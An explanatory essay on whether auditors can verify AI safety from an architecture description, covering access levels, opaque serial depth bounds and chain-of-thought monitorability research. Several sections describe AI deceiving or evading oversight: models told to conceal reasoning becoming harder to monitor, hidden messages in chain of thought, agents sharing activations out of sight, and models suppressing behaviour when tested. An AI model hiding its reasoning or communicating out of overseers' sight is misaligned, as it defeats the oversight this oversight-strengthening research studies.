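# Can an outside party verify that an AI system is safe from a description of its architecture?

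## What an architecture description contains and what an auditor is asked to verify

An architecture description covers an AI model's components, how they connect, how large they are and how the model runs. It leaves out the numbers the model learned in training. Developers of openly released models routinely publish such descriptions. The question is whether an outside party, such as a regulator or an auditor working for a customer, could verify that a model is safe by reading one.

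An architecture description cannot by itself show that a trained model is safe, because the same architecture can hold harmless or dangerous weights, and because much of what a model does in the world depends on the software and instructions around it. The description does support a few useful bounds, such as the most text the model can take in at once or the longest run of computation it can do before it has to output something. To check a claim about behaviour, an auditor needs the model itself and, for some claims, the data and records from training.

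### Architecture, weights, training and settings

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers in sequence. Each layer multiplies and adds, using stored numbers called weights or parameters. The intermediate results, called activations, change with every input, while the weights stay fixed. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the input, and runs the model again.

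The architecture fixes how many weights a model has and where each one enters the calculation, but not their values. A model computes *f*(*x*; *θ*), where *x* is the input text and *θ* is the full list of weights. The architecture determines *f*, which gives a different model for each setting of *θ*, and training determines which setting is used. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the architecture of two open models in a few paragraphs. For the larger model, *θ* has 116.8 billion entries, which fill a file of 60.8 gibibytes.

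Training usually comes in stages. In pre-training, the developer gradually adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in a very large body of text. DeepSeek (2026) reports using 33 trillion tokens for the larger DeepSeek-V4 model. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, rewarding outputs that met criteria specific to each field, and then trained a single model to imitate them. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the pre-training data for gpt-oss and later taught the models to refuse harmful requests. None of these choices can be seen in the architecture. The gpt-oss models would have the same number of layers if OpenAI had skipped the filter or rewarded the wrong behavior by mistake.

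Many current models also learn in post-training to write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. It matters to auditors because people can read it, unlike raw activations, but it may not faithfully reflect the computation behind it.

A model's behavior also depends on the settings under which a company runs it. An operator adjusts how long gpt-oss reasons by putting a phrase such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message, and can turn web browsing and code execution on or off there too. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that scaffolding, the software that builds a model's prompts and carries out its actions, can change performance significantly while the underlying model stays the same, so someone who knew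 every weight would still need to know what the model is connected to.

### What a full description would state

Published descriptions vary in detail, but a full one for a language model would cover roughly the items below. The values are for gpt-oss-120b.

| Item | What it fixes | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Layer types | The operations each layer performs | Attention, which combines information across tokens, then a mixture-of-experts block |
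| Layer count | How many layers each token's numbers pass through | 36 |
| Width | How many numbers represent a token between layers | 2,880 |
| Parameter count | How many weights training has to set | 116.8 billion, of which 5.1 billion act on any one token |
| Vocabulary | How many distinct tokens exist | 201,088 |
| Context length | The most tokens the model can take in at once | 131,072 |
| Recurrence or persistent memory | Whether internal state loops back through the layers, or survives between sessions, without becoming text | None described |
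| Feedback of outputs | How an output becomes the next input | Autoregressive: each new token joins the input for the next |

The gap between 116.8 billion and 5.1 billion comes from the mixture-of-experts design. Each mixture-of-experts block holds 128 small networks, called experts, and a router sends every token to four of them. The attention layers alternate between covering the whole context and covering a window of only 128 tokens. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes Google's 27-billion-parameter model in similar detail, which has five short-range attention layers for every long-range one and a context of 128K tokens.

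For gpt-oss the row on recurrence looks like a formality. For anyone who wants to oversee a model it may be the row that matters most. In an ordinary transformer, the design that all these models share, the result of a full pass through the layers can go back to the bottom of the stack only as a token, and people can read tokens. A design that loops activations back through the layers removes that checkpoint, and so does one in which several agents exchange activations instead of text. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) makes the case that such designs could rapidly make chains of thought much harder to monitor, and that companies exploring them should share evidence about the effect. (Redwood is an AI safety research organisation.)

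Minor details in an architecture description also matter. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes an add-on network that drafts several tokens ahead, using both tokens and the main model's last-layer activations. The network has an innocent purpose, which is to generate text faster, but a reader who knew only that Gemma 4 was an "autoregressive transformer" would not have guessed that this extra path existed.

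Outsiders often have no architecture description to read. *Reflective Compositional Grounding for Natural-Language-to-SPARQL* (2026), a paper on turning questions into database queries, lists no architecture or size for GPT-5.5 in its table of models, because the documentation it cites discloses neither. Google DeepMind likewise puts a dash for the parameter count of Claude Fable 5, the closed model at the top of the leaderboard it reproduces.

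### Kinds of access

A description is one of many things a developer might show an auditor. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) provides the usual terms for sorting them, three taken from software testing and two new. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the model and see the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probabilities the model gave to each token or some of its activations. White-box access is unrestricted, so the auditor can inspect the weights and activations, run the model, and fine-tune it, which means training it further to see what behavior emerges. De facto white-box access, one of the new terms, lets the auditor run the same procedures indirectly, for instance through an interface to the developer's servers, without being able to copy the weights. The other new term,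 outside-the-box access, covers information about how the developer built and uses the system, including source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the findings of internal tests.

The definitions of these access levels have shifted slightly. Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as white-box access, while the newer paper by Charnock and colleagues classifies it as grey-box. Under the newer definitions, an auditor with black-box access can also see the raw chain of thought. Anyone comparing two audits that both report "grey-box access" should therefore check what the auditors could do.

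Architecture-only disclosure is a small part of outside-the-box access. It provides documentation without the code, data, test results or model. Casper and colleagues list the techniques that each kind of access permits, and outside-the-box information alone allows no queries, attacks or fine-tuning. An auditor who has only the description therefore cannot run any tests.

Charnock and colleagues sort the information that evaluators of dangerous capabilities could use into training data, deployment configurations, internal evaluations and safety mitigations, with no category for the model's own architecture. They mention architecture only as a trade secret at risk, since an evaluator who sees token probabilities may be able to work out the model's width from them. Leaving it out makes sense for their purpose, because nobody can tell from a layer count whether a model could help with a cyberattack.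 It would make less sense for an evaluator worried about reasoning that the model doesn't write out.

The outside party must also be independent of the developer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) ask that individual auditors hold no direct financial stake in the companies they assess, that audit firms not rely materially on any one client's fees, and that payment not depend on the result. They do not consider a company's internal audit department independent, even if it is somewhat separate from the product teams.

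### Turning "safe" into claims that someone can check

The claim that an AI system is "safe" is too vague for an auditor to verify, because it doesn't specify which harm the system is safe against, who is using it or what tools are attached. Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and their example is a figure for the computing power used in training.

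Open models show the difficulty clearly. OpenAI warns that determined attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss to bypass its refusals. It also expects other companies to build the models into systems that it will not control, which is why it called its document a model card and not a system card. OpenAI therefore asked narrower questions, including whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability or for cyber capability. An outsider can at least say what would count as an answer to that question.

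Another reason to break "safe" into separate claims is that, according to Brundage and colleagues, risk emerges from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and company governance. They add that a model can cause harm even if its developer only uses it internally. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. Calling a system "safe" based on a description of its architecture would be a very clear example.

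Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, offer a workable template for claims: the model reliably does X in context C, where an auditor can determine whether the model does X using test cases that the auditor controls. Not every claim fits this template, but using it forces the developer to name both the behaviour and the circumstances. The evidence an auditor then needs depends a good deal on the type of claim.

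The easiest claim to verify is that a model has a capability, because one convincing demonstration is enough and requires only black-box access. It is harder to verify that a capability is absent, because when an auditor fails to get working attack code out of a model, the model may lack the ability or the auditor may have asked badly. Brundage and colleagues therefore word their sample conclusion for the lowest of their four levels of assurance carefully: "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks".

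A claim that a company follows its own procedures is more about what its staff did than about the model. For example, an auditor has to check whether staff ran the tests that the safety policy requires before a release, and whether anyone acted on the results. Because an architecture description doesn't record any of this, the auditor needs decision logs, meeting notes and interviews.

Claims that a model lacks some property are the hard ones to verify. Examples are that it has no hidden objective (a goal it pursues without disclosing it) or that it does not deceive its overseers. Casper and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system; queries can reveal failures but cannot show that there are none. Seth and Sankarapu add that a model that suppresses the property whenever someone tests for it produces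 the same test record as a model that never had it. They accept behavioural tests as sufficient for showing that a capability exists and for bounding things like bias. To show the absence of hidden objectives or deception, they want evidence from inside the model, though they concede that the methods for reading that evidence are not yet mature enough to close the gap. They call an absence claim based on behaviour alone "fragile", since it may well be true, but failing to observe a property does not establish that it is absent.

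Some claims that a system lacks a capability are easy to verify, though, because the system lacks a part that the capability requires. The gpt-oss models take only text, so nobody needs to test whether one can recognise a face in a photograph unless someone connects it to a program that describes pictures.

Claims that some quantity stays below a limit can work the same way. Auditors have to estimate some limits by testing, such as how far a model's decisions differ between groups of people, but other limits follow from how the model is built. As configured, gpt-oss-120b takes in at most 131,072 tokens at a time, which anyone can learn from the description without querying the model. A company could still extend what the whole system remembers by giving the model a file for notes. A limit on opaque serial depth bears more directly on safety. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought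 through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines this depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps such as chain of thought. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that an assessor can determine before training begins, but the assessor needs the training recipe and the intended deployment configuration as well as the architecture.

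## What can be proved from an architecture alone

Most of what anyone can prove about a model from its architecture concerns how much reasoning it can do without writing anything down. The proofs come from computational complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems require.

### Why a standard transformer has to write out long reasoning

Information inside a standard transformer moves up through the layers or, through attention, forward along the text, but never back down, so a result can return to the lowest layer only as a token. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any long enough chain of steps, each depending on the result of the one before, must pass through the chain of thought at some point.

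*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path through it, which is roughly the time it needs when gates work in parallel. The paper examines which problems a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve as the input grows. If the transformer rounds every number to a fixed number of bits and answers immediately, it can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰, which circuits of constant depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. Earlier results that allowed more precision gave a larger class, TC⁰, whose circuits also have gates that take a majority vote. With *T* steps of chain of thought, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* gates can.

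In one example from Li and colleagues, the task is to work out where each of five objects ends up after a long list of rearrangements. A transformer can apply the rearrangements one at a time in its chain of thought, as a person would on paper. Without a chain of thought, a fixed-precision transformer cannot solve the problem for lists of every length, because the problem lies outside AC⁰. For the more generous TC⁰ model, the same conclusion depends on a conjecture that most complexity theorists believe. Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on this task and on two others thought to be inherently serial. The models needed only a few layers to succeed with a chain of thought, but without one they needed a great many or failed altogether.

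According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results for transformers without chain of thought put them inside TC⁰, while transformers with an unlimited chain can carry out any computation. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that even a small increase in the number of written steps strictly enlarges the set of problems a transformer can solve. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) finds that replacing the chain with filler reduces accuracy to chance on a serial enough task, but none of its proofs require the chain to be faithful or readable. Korbak and colleagues concede that a model could use its tokens with meanings that people cannot decode, though they expect current models not to, because pre-training on human text gives them a strong tendency to use words as people do.

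These theorems describe a fixed number of layers and an input that grows without limit. A real model has dozens of layers and a fixed maximum context, so an auditor needs a specific number for that depth and context length.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues supply one. They describe a network as a circuit in which every wire carries a single number at a fixed precision. A gate may combine two numbers by an associative operation, such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger of the two. Or it may apply a function to one number, provided that the function consists of smooth (strictly, analytic) pieces, which covers the functions that neural networks normally use. The depth of a network *f* with weights *θ* is then:

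Depth(*f*, *θ*) = the minimum, over all circuits of reasonable size that compute the same function, of the longest path from an input wire to an output gate

"Reasonable size" means polynomial in the number of parameters. Without that limit, a lookup table listing the answer to every possible input would count as a shallow circuit. Taking the minimum prevents a wasteful implementation from making a network's reasoning look deeper than it is.

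A language model runs its network many times, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues take a copy of the network for each run and join the copies, outputs to inputs, into one large circuit. They then mark some nodes as readable. In an ordinary model, these are the prompt and every token the model generates. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between a readable node and the readable nodes that feed into it.

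Finding the minimum circuit is generally intractable, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound, and the model's code describes one. To calculate the bound, a search starts at each readable node and traces back through everything that feeds it, adding up the depth along the way and stopping wherever it reaches another readable node. The depth of the longest path is the bound. Adding up *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* steps, rounded up, because gates can add the numbers in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, until one sum remains.

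The worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and applies the ReLU (1 step), which makes 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies its four inputs by weights (1 step, since the multiplications happen side by side), adds the four products (2 steps) and applies the ReLU (1 step), which makes 4.
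- The output unit multiplies its four inputs by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), which makes 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. This calculation doesn't use the weights' values, so an auditor can compute the bound from a description of the architecture, and the bound holds whatever training does. Some weight values would give a shallower function (if every weight were zero, the output would never change), but none could give a deeper one.

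For Google's Gemma 3 models, with *T* standing for the number of tokens in the context, the same method gives:

| Model | Upper bound | At maximum context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T* | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ *T* | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ *T* | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* | 11,662 |

The 27B figure is easy to reconstruct. The model has 52 short-range layers, each with a depth of 185, and ten long-range layers, each with a depth of 165 + 2 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the context length in tokens. The 2 log₂ *T* term arises because attention sums over the whole context twice. Looking up the input token, the final normalisation and the output step add 52 more. At the maximum context of 128,000 tokens, log₂ *T* rounds up to 17, so the 2 log₂ *T* terms contribute 340 across the ten long-range layers and the total depth is 11,662.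 Doubling the context would add only 20 to that total.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a calculator that works directly on a model's code. It takes seconds where the hand calculation can take hours, and its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher. Comparing two models' upper bounds shows little about which model is deeper unless the bounds are about equally tight. The calculator gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts design with 11 billion active parameters and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues inferred that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower. But their design had 28 layers to Gemma's 48, and they ran it at a context of only 512 tokens. When Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) applied the calculator to Gemma 4 in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, the mixture-of-experts model scored 21,235 and the larger dense model 13,750. The first figure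 is inflated because the code sorts tokens by expert to save time, and the calculator counts the sorting as depth.

### How the bound grows in other designs

Comparing kinds of architecture is more useful, because the differences between them are far too large for loose bounds to explain. In the table, *L* is the number of layers, *T* the number of tokens, *D* the width and *K* the number of reasoning steps. The formulas leave out constant factors.

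| Design | What can pass along unread | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Activations within the pass that produces one token | *L* (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Recurrent network | An internal state handed from each token to the next | (*L* + *T*) log *D* |
| Continuous latent reasoning | Whole "thoughts", fed back as activations | *L* *K* (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Persistent unreadable memory | Stored activations from any earlier session | No bound from *L*, *T* and *D* |

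The recurrent network's bound depends on *T* itself rather than on its logarithm, which at 128,000 tokens means 128,000 instead of 17. If people cannot read the vectors, continuous latent reasoning multiplies the depth of a full pass by the number of steps. If Gemma 3 27B reasoned this way for a thousand steps, its bound would rise from 11,662 to nearly 12 million. A model with persistent memory can build each stored item on earlier unread ones, so only the number of times it runs or writes to memory limits the depth.

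Because the definition counts the shallowest circuit, a design's label is not always a good guide to its row. Mamba models normally run by passing a hidden state from token to token, as recurrent models do, but Sheffield and colleagues point out that an equivalent parallel calculation gives the same outputs with only moderately more depth than a transformer.

For looped transformers, the error can go the other way, making an estimate of hidden depth too low. These models run the same layers several times before producing each token, so the obvious estimate is the depth of one loop times the number of loops. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (MBaert, 2026) describes a case where that estimate fails. Transformers cache intermediate values for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Suppose a model makes ten passes per token but has cache slots for only five, so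 the sixth pass overwrites what the first pass stored. The first pass for the next token can then read a result from the sixth pass for the previous one. This sends information back down the stack without turning it into text, so the hidden depth can grow with the length of the text even though no token gets more than ten passes. A description that gave the number of loops but left out the cache layout would support a false bound, a point that also came up in the dispute over OpenAI's Astra model.

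### NLS depth and what it needs besides the architecture

All these figures depend on which nodes count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide: test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what is in the node, or consider what training optimised the node to do. The first needs a trained model. Sheffield and colleagues developed the second into a stricter rule, and they call the resulting measure NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. A set of nodes counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

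- The model started from pre-training that taught those nodes to imitate material people can understand, which includes code and images as well as prose.
- The nodes output only tokens whose meanings came from that pre-training, apart from a few with plain assigned meanings such as "end of text".
- Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as a code for some other type of data, such as another network's activations.

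They also point out that, under these conditions, training must not pass gradients, the signals that determine how each weight changes, back through the tokens as if they were continuous values. Tokens adjusted that way could come to carry information with no human meaning.

Some designs that look harmless when described count as deep under the conditions. In "abstract chain of thought", a developer gives an ordinary transformer some extra tokens with no assigned meaning and trains it to reason with them. The architecture hardly changes, but the NLS depth is multiplied by the number of reasoning steps. A system that translated its activations into blocks of English after every pass, and translated them back before the next, would also count as deep if training had optimised the English to reconstruct the activations.

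A company can determine a model's NLS figure before training begins, since ordinary post-training, including reinforcement learning, never changes it. But the architecture alone is not enough, because it doesn't show whether the model's tokens got their meanings from human text or whether the company will let copies of the model exchange activations. An outsider who accepts an NLS figure is therefore also accepting claims about what the company did in training and how it will run the model. Redwood Research suggests that outside evaluators could verify such figures without seeing the architecture, through interviews with employees and a way for staff to report false statements to the evaluators.

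NLS depth also counts gates differently. A gate can be any function that turns two 32-bit values into one, so several of the earlier steps often fit into a single gate. Gemma 3 1B scores 1,954 on this measure and 4,490 on Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, though it is the same model. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend that companies with secret architectures report their depth as a multiple of a public model's, calculated in the same way. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, width *d* and context length *S*, they give a rule of thumb, with both logarithms rounded up:

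NLS depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

With the published figures for gpt-oss-120b, the formula gives a depth of 36 × (48 + 17 + 17), or about 3,000. This is approximate because the formula assumes ordinary layers instead of mixture-of-experts blocks and windowed attention. Among open models with a readable chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000. They estimate that if past trends continue, scaling up standard transformers will double the depth only every three to four years, so a switch to latent reasoning would stand out.

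The depth measure can be misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores unusually high because each of its 61 layers runs two long normalisation routines, each adding 100 to the depth. Each routine works on only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it could not perform any concerning hidden reasoning, and Sheffield and colleagues call the high score a flaw in their definition. A more serious problem is that if many deeply recurrent models exchanged activations instead of text, the amount of hidden computation could rise enormously with little change in depth. For that case, Sheffield and colleagues propose a separate measure, the total number of operations a system can perform without passing through readable text.

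### DiffusionGemma: one architecture, two answers

DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model based on the mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4, shows how much the choice of readable nodes matters. It starts with a block of random tokens, called a canvas, and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps. Between steps it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends the candidate tokens according to their probabilities. People can read the tokens but can't directly read the vectors.

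Engels and colleagues calculated the depth both ways. If the states between steps are unreadable, the bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If they are readable, it is 23,571, or 1.1 times. (The higher figure assumes all 48 steps, whereas the model usually stops after 12 to 16.)

To find out which figure was fairer, they stripped the trained model's vectors down to the candidate tokens with a probability of at least 3%. Performance on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks did not drop. They then examined these candidates on 800 real user prompts. Even in the first steps, more than 85% were the token the model eventually wrote there, a token it wrote nearby, or one similar in meaning to either. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 did about equally well on tests of how well a monitor could follow their reasoning. But those tests ran over many canvases, and from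 one canvas to the next DiffusionGemma works much like an ordinary model.

They also found reasoning that does not appear in the final text. When asked to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3, the model sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the later terms, and only then replaced it. A monitor with access only to the finished answer would miss a digit that the model used in its arithmetic.

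Engels and colleagues lean towards the lower figure but call the argument for it "not airtight". Sheffield and colleagues class DiffusionGemma as deep, because the vectors fall outside the space of tokens that pre-training gave meaning to. Both positions seem defensible, and we cannot choose between them from the architecture alone, because the case for the lower figure rests on experiments with the trained weights. Engels and colleagues warn that a similar model trained differently, such as with heavy reinforcement learning, might be much more opaque.

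### What a depth bound leaves open

A low bound is more informative than a high one because it rules out long hidden computations for every possible setting of the weights, whereas a high bound may only mean that nobody has found a shallower circuit. Even a tight bound limits only which hidden computations a model could perform, and the weights determine which ones it does perform.

It is also hard to say what a bound of 11,662 rules out in practice. To show that a model could not plan a particular kind of sabotage without writing anything down, someone would have to prove that the planning needs a deeper circuit. Complexity theory is far from such proofs. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) notes that strong lower bounds are unknown even for majority-vote circuits of depth three. The claim that dangerous planning must show up in the text is therefore a plausible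 conjecture, supported by experiments on tasks such as shuffling. Korbak and colleagues add that some dangerous actions may not need much reasoning.

A low NLS depth also does not guarantee that the text is informative. If reinforcement learning gradually turns a model's chain of thought into gibberish, its NLS depth stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a measure that depended on how the text turned out could not be determined before training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a standard transformer could, in principle, hide a second message in normal-looking text so that no monitor could detect it. However, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that an added training objective made chains of thought more useful to monitors, including in models where they had become less useful.

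In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) report the most direct test of whether depth matters for monitoring. They used Ouro, a family of small looped models from ByteDance that can run with different numbers of loops on the same weights, so they could vary depth without changing the training. On five of their eight tasks, they put the correct answer into the question as the user's guess and checked whether the model admitted in its chain of thought that it had relied on the guess. When they told the 1.4-billion-parameter model to conceal this, going from four loops to eight cut its monitorability score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions. The score fell less on engineering questions and stayed fairly stable on the other five tasks. Looped models were not systematically harder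 to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth, although that comparison is noisier because the models also differed in their training. Depth therefore seems to be a reasonable warning sign that a model may be hard to monitor, but a poor substitute for testing it.

### Other facts a description establishes

A full description also settles some more mundane matters, most of them by simple arithmetic.

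| Fact | What it follows from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost | Each active weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token | About 10 billion operations per token for gpt-oss-120b, before attention |
| Memory for the weights | The parameter count and the number of bits per weight | 60.8 gibibytes for gpt-oss-120b |
| Memory for the context | How many layers must keep values for every token | 10 of the 62 layers in Gemma 3 27B |
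| Input and output channels | The types of data that the first and last layers handle | Text only for gpt-oss |

An auditor can work out what hardware a copy of the system would need from its compute and memory requirements. The channels between agents matter more for oversight, and a depth figure can miss some of them, since sharing a cache could let agents communicate out of sight while adding very little depth. Redwood Research asks companies to say whether their agents send each other activations, whether shared memories consist of activations, and whether one agent receives parts of another's cache. An auditor can also use a complete computation graph, which lists every operation and connection, to find unwanted components that someone has built into the architecture.

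## Why an architecture does not settle whether a model is safe

Most claims about safety depend on the values of a model's weights, unlike a depth bound, which holds for any weights. A model with a single unit is enough to demonstrate this dependence.

Suppose a filter receives one number, *d*, which is 1 for a dangerous request and 0 for a harmless one. It calculates *w*·*d* + *b* and refuses the request if the result is above 0. Training sets the weight *w* and the constant *b*.

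| *w* | *b* | Result for a dangerous request | Result for a harmless request | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | Refuses only dangerous requests |
| −2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | Refuses only harmless requests |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Refuses everything |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | Refuses nothing |

All four filters have the same architecture description: one input, one weight, one constant and a threshold at 0. A filter with a yes-or-no input and a yes-or-no output can behave in only four ways, and these filters cover all of them, so the description doesn't rule out any behavior.

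The description of a real model leaves much more unspecified. Gemma 3 27B has 27 billion weights. At 16 bits each, the description omits 432 billion bits, or 54 gigabytes. Some changes to these bits don't affect behaviour (for example, swapping two units in a layer along with all their connections), but the bits contain everything the model learned in training.

Universal approximation theorems show how wide the range of possible behaviour is. The output of a ReLU unit with one input is flat up to some point and slopes from there on. Adding enough of these bent lines together can approximate any unbroken curve as closely as one likes. The classical result, which *Transformers Are Universally Consistent* (2025) summarises, extends this to many inputs: a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if the layer is wide enough. Yun, Bhojanapalli and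 colleagues proved a similar theorem for transformers that receive information about each token's position in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (2019).

These theorems apply to networks that can be made as large as accuracy requires, so they don't show that a network of Gemma's size can compute everything, and the limits on serial computation still apply to it. Fine-tuning gives a more direct argument about a particular architecture. If attackers can train gpt-oss to stop refusing harmful requests, as OpenAI warns, then a model with the same 36 layers can refuse or comply depending on its weights.

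None of this shows how likely a real model is to be unsafe. A random setting of 432 billion bits would almost certainly produce gibberish. Training doesn't pick settings at random, so even if someone could count the dangerous settings, the count would not give the probability that a company's training run ended in one.

### How much it helps to know the kind of model

An architecture description narrows the possibilities somewhat. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) shows when that helps an auditor who can otherwise only query the model.

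In their setting, a platform runs a model that gives yes-or-no answers about people, and an auditor wants to know whether the model treats two groups alike. The auditor measures demographic parity, here the difference between the two groups' rates of "yes". The platform first tells the auditor which class of models it uses, such as decision trees of a certain depth, but not which model. The auditor then sends queries and records the answers. After the audit, the platform can switch to any other model in the class that gives the same answers to those queries. Audited systems have changed in practice. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) cites a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook, during which the algorithm changed without notice.

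The auditor needs to know how far such a switch could move the result. The difference between the groups lies between −1 and 1, so a switch could change it by at most 2.

How much an auditor can learn from knowing a model's class depends on the class's capacity, roughly its ability to reproduce any pattern of answers. Godinot and colleagues illustrate this with a "dictionary" model, which stores answers for *m* inputs and answers "no" to everything else. Suppose there are 1,000 possible inputs, 300 from one group and 700 from the other. If the auditor knows that *m* is 10, their formula gives a range of 10/300 + 10/700, or about 0.05, before the auditor sends any queries, so the description alone almost settles the question. If *m* is 1,000, the range is 2 and the description doesn't help. If *m* is 500, even the best choice of 300 queries barely brings the range down to 1.

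At the extreme are classes that can produce every possible pattern of answers, as the one-unit filter can. An answer to one query then says nothing about any other input, and Godinot and colleagues proved that:

Range after the audit = 2 − (share of the first group queried + share of the second group queried)

An auditor who has queried a tenth of each group is left with a range of 1.8. Only the number of queries from each group matters, so no way of choosing them can beat random sampling. (A random sample still gives a good estimate for the model the platform showed, but it can't constrain what the platform does next.) An auditor who doesn't know the class is in the same position, because any pattern of answers is then possible. An auditor therefore needs to know the class to do better than random sampling, but knowing it is not always enough.

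Godinot and colleagues also tested 500 configurations of four common types of model on data about income, reoffending and students' grades. When the auditor queried a tenth of the inputs, the range grew with capacity and came close to 2 on two of the three datasets. The configurations that predicted best were mostly easy to audit, so an honest platform would often end up with an auditable model without trying. But a dishonest platform could pick the configuration hardest to audit and, in most cases, lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

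These experiments covered only yes-or-no classifiers on tables of data, but language models have far greater capacity, so there is little reason to expect that knowing their number of layers would help a black-box auditor more. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need either more than black-box access or certificates they can check.

Even with extra documents, a developer can cheat by training many models and showing the auditor whichever one looks best. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) points out that retraining the model from the same code and data would not expose this, since the developer never tampered with the weights and can leave the other training runs out of its account. Direct edits to the weights are easier to catch because they show up in the code.

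### Why having the weights does not make verification easy

With the weights, an auditor can in principle prove that a property holds for every input instead of testing a sample. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this for some small networks. The method writes the network as a set of equations, adds the negation of the property, and searches for an input that satisfies both. Any such input is a counterexample, and if the search shows that none exists, the property holds.

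The search is hard because the solver must settle which ReLU units output zero before the equations become easy to solve. A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Absence claims are hard to verify partly because a proof that no input violates the property may have to work through a huge number of cases, whereas a violating input is easy to check once someone has found it.

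NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and the problems that arise in practice can be easier. Reluplex lets units break the ReLU rule temporarily, repairs them one by one, and splits the problem into cases only when it has to, so many units never need splitting. Katz and colleagues used it on 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each, from a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. They proved, for example, that a network would always report no conflict if the other aircraft was far enough away. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only 10 to 20 hidden units. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the approach to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

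A large language model is much harder to verify, partly because it is much bigger. The aircraft networks' properties were also easy to write as inequalities about distance, speed and direction. No comparable formula exists for "does not help with a cyberattack", so even a solver with unlimited computing power would have no formal statement to prove.

Rice's theorem seems to rule out verification altogether. Under the theorem, if some programs have a property that concerns what programs do and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) explain the intuition in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. If a perfect verifier for aligned behaviour existed, someone could write a model that ran the verifier on its own code and then did the opposite of what the verifier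 predicted.

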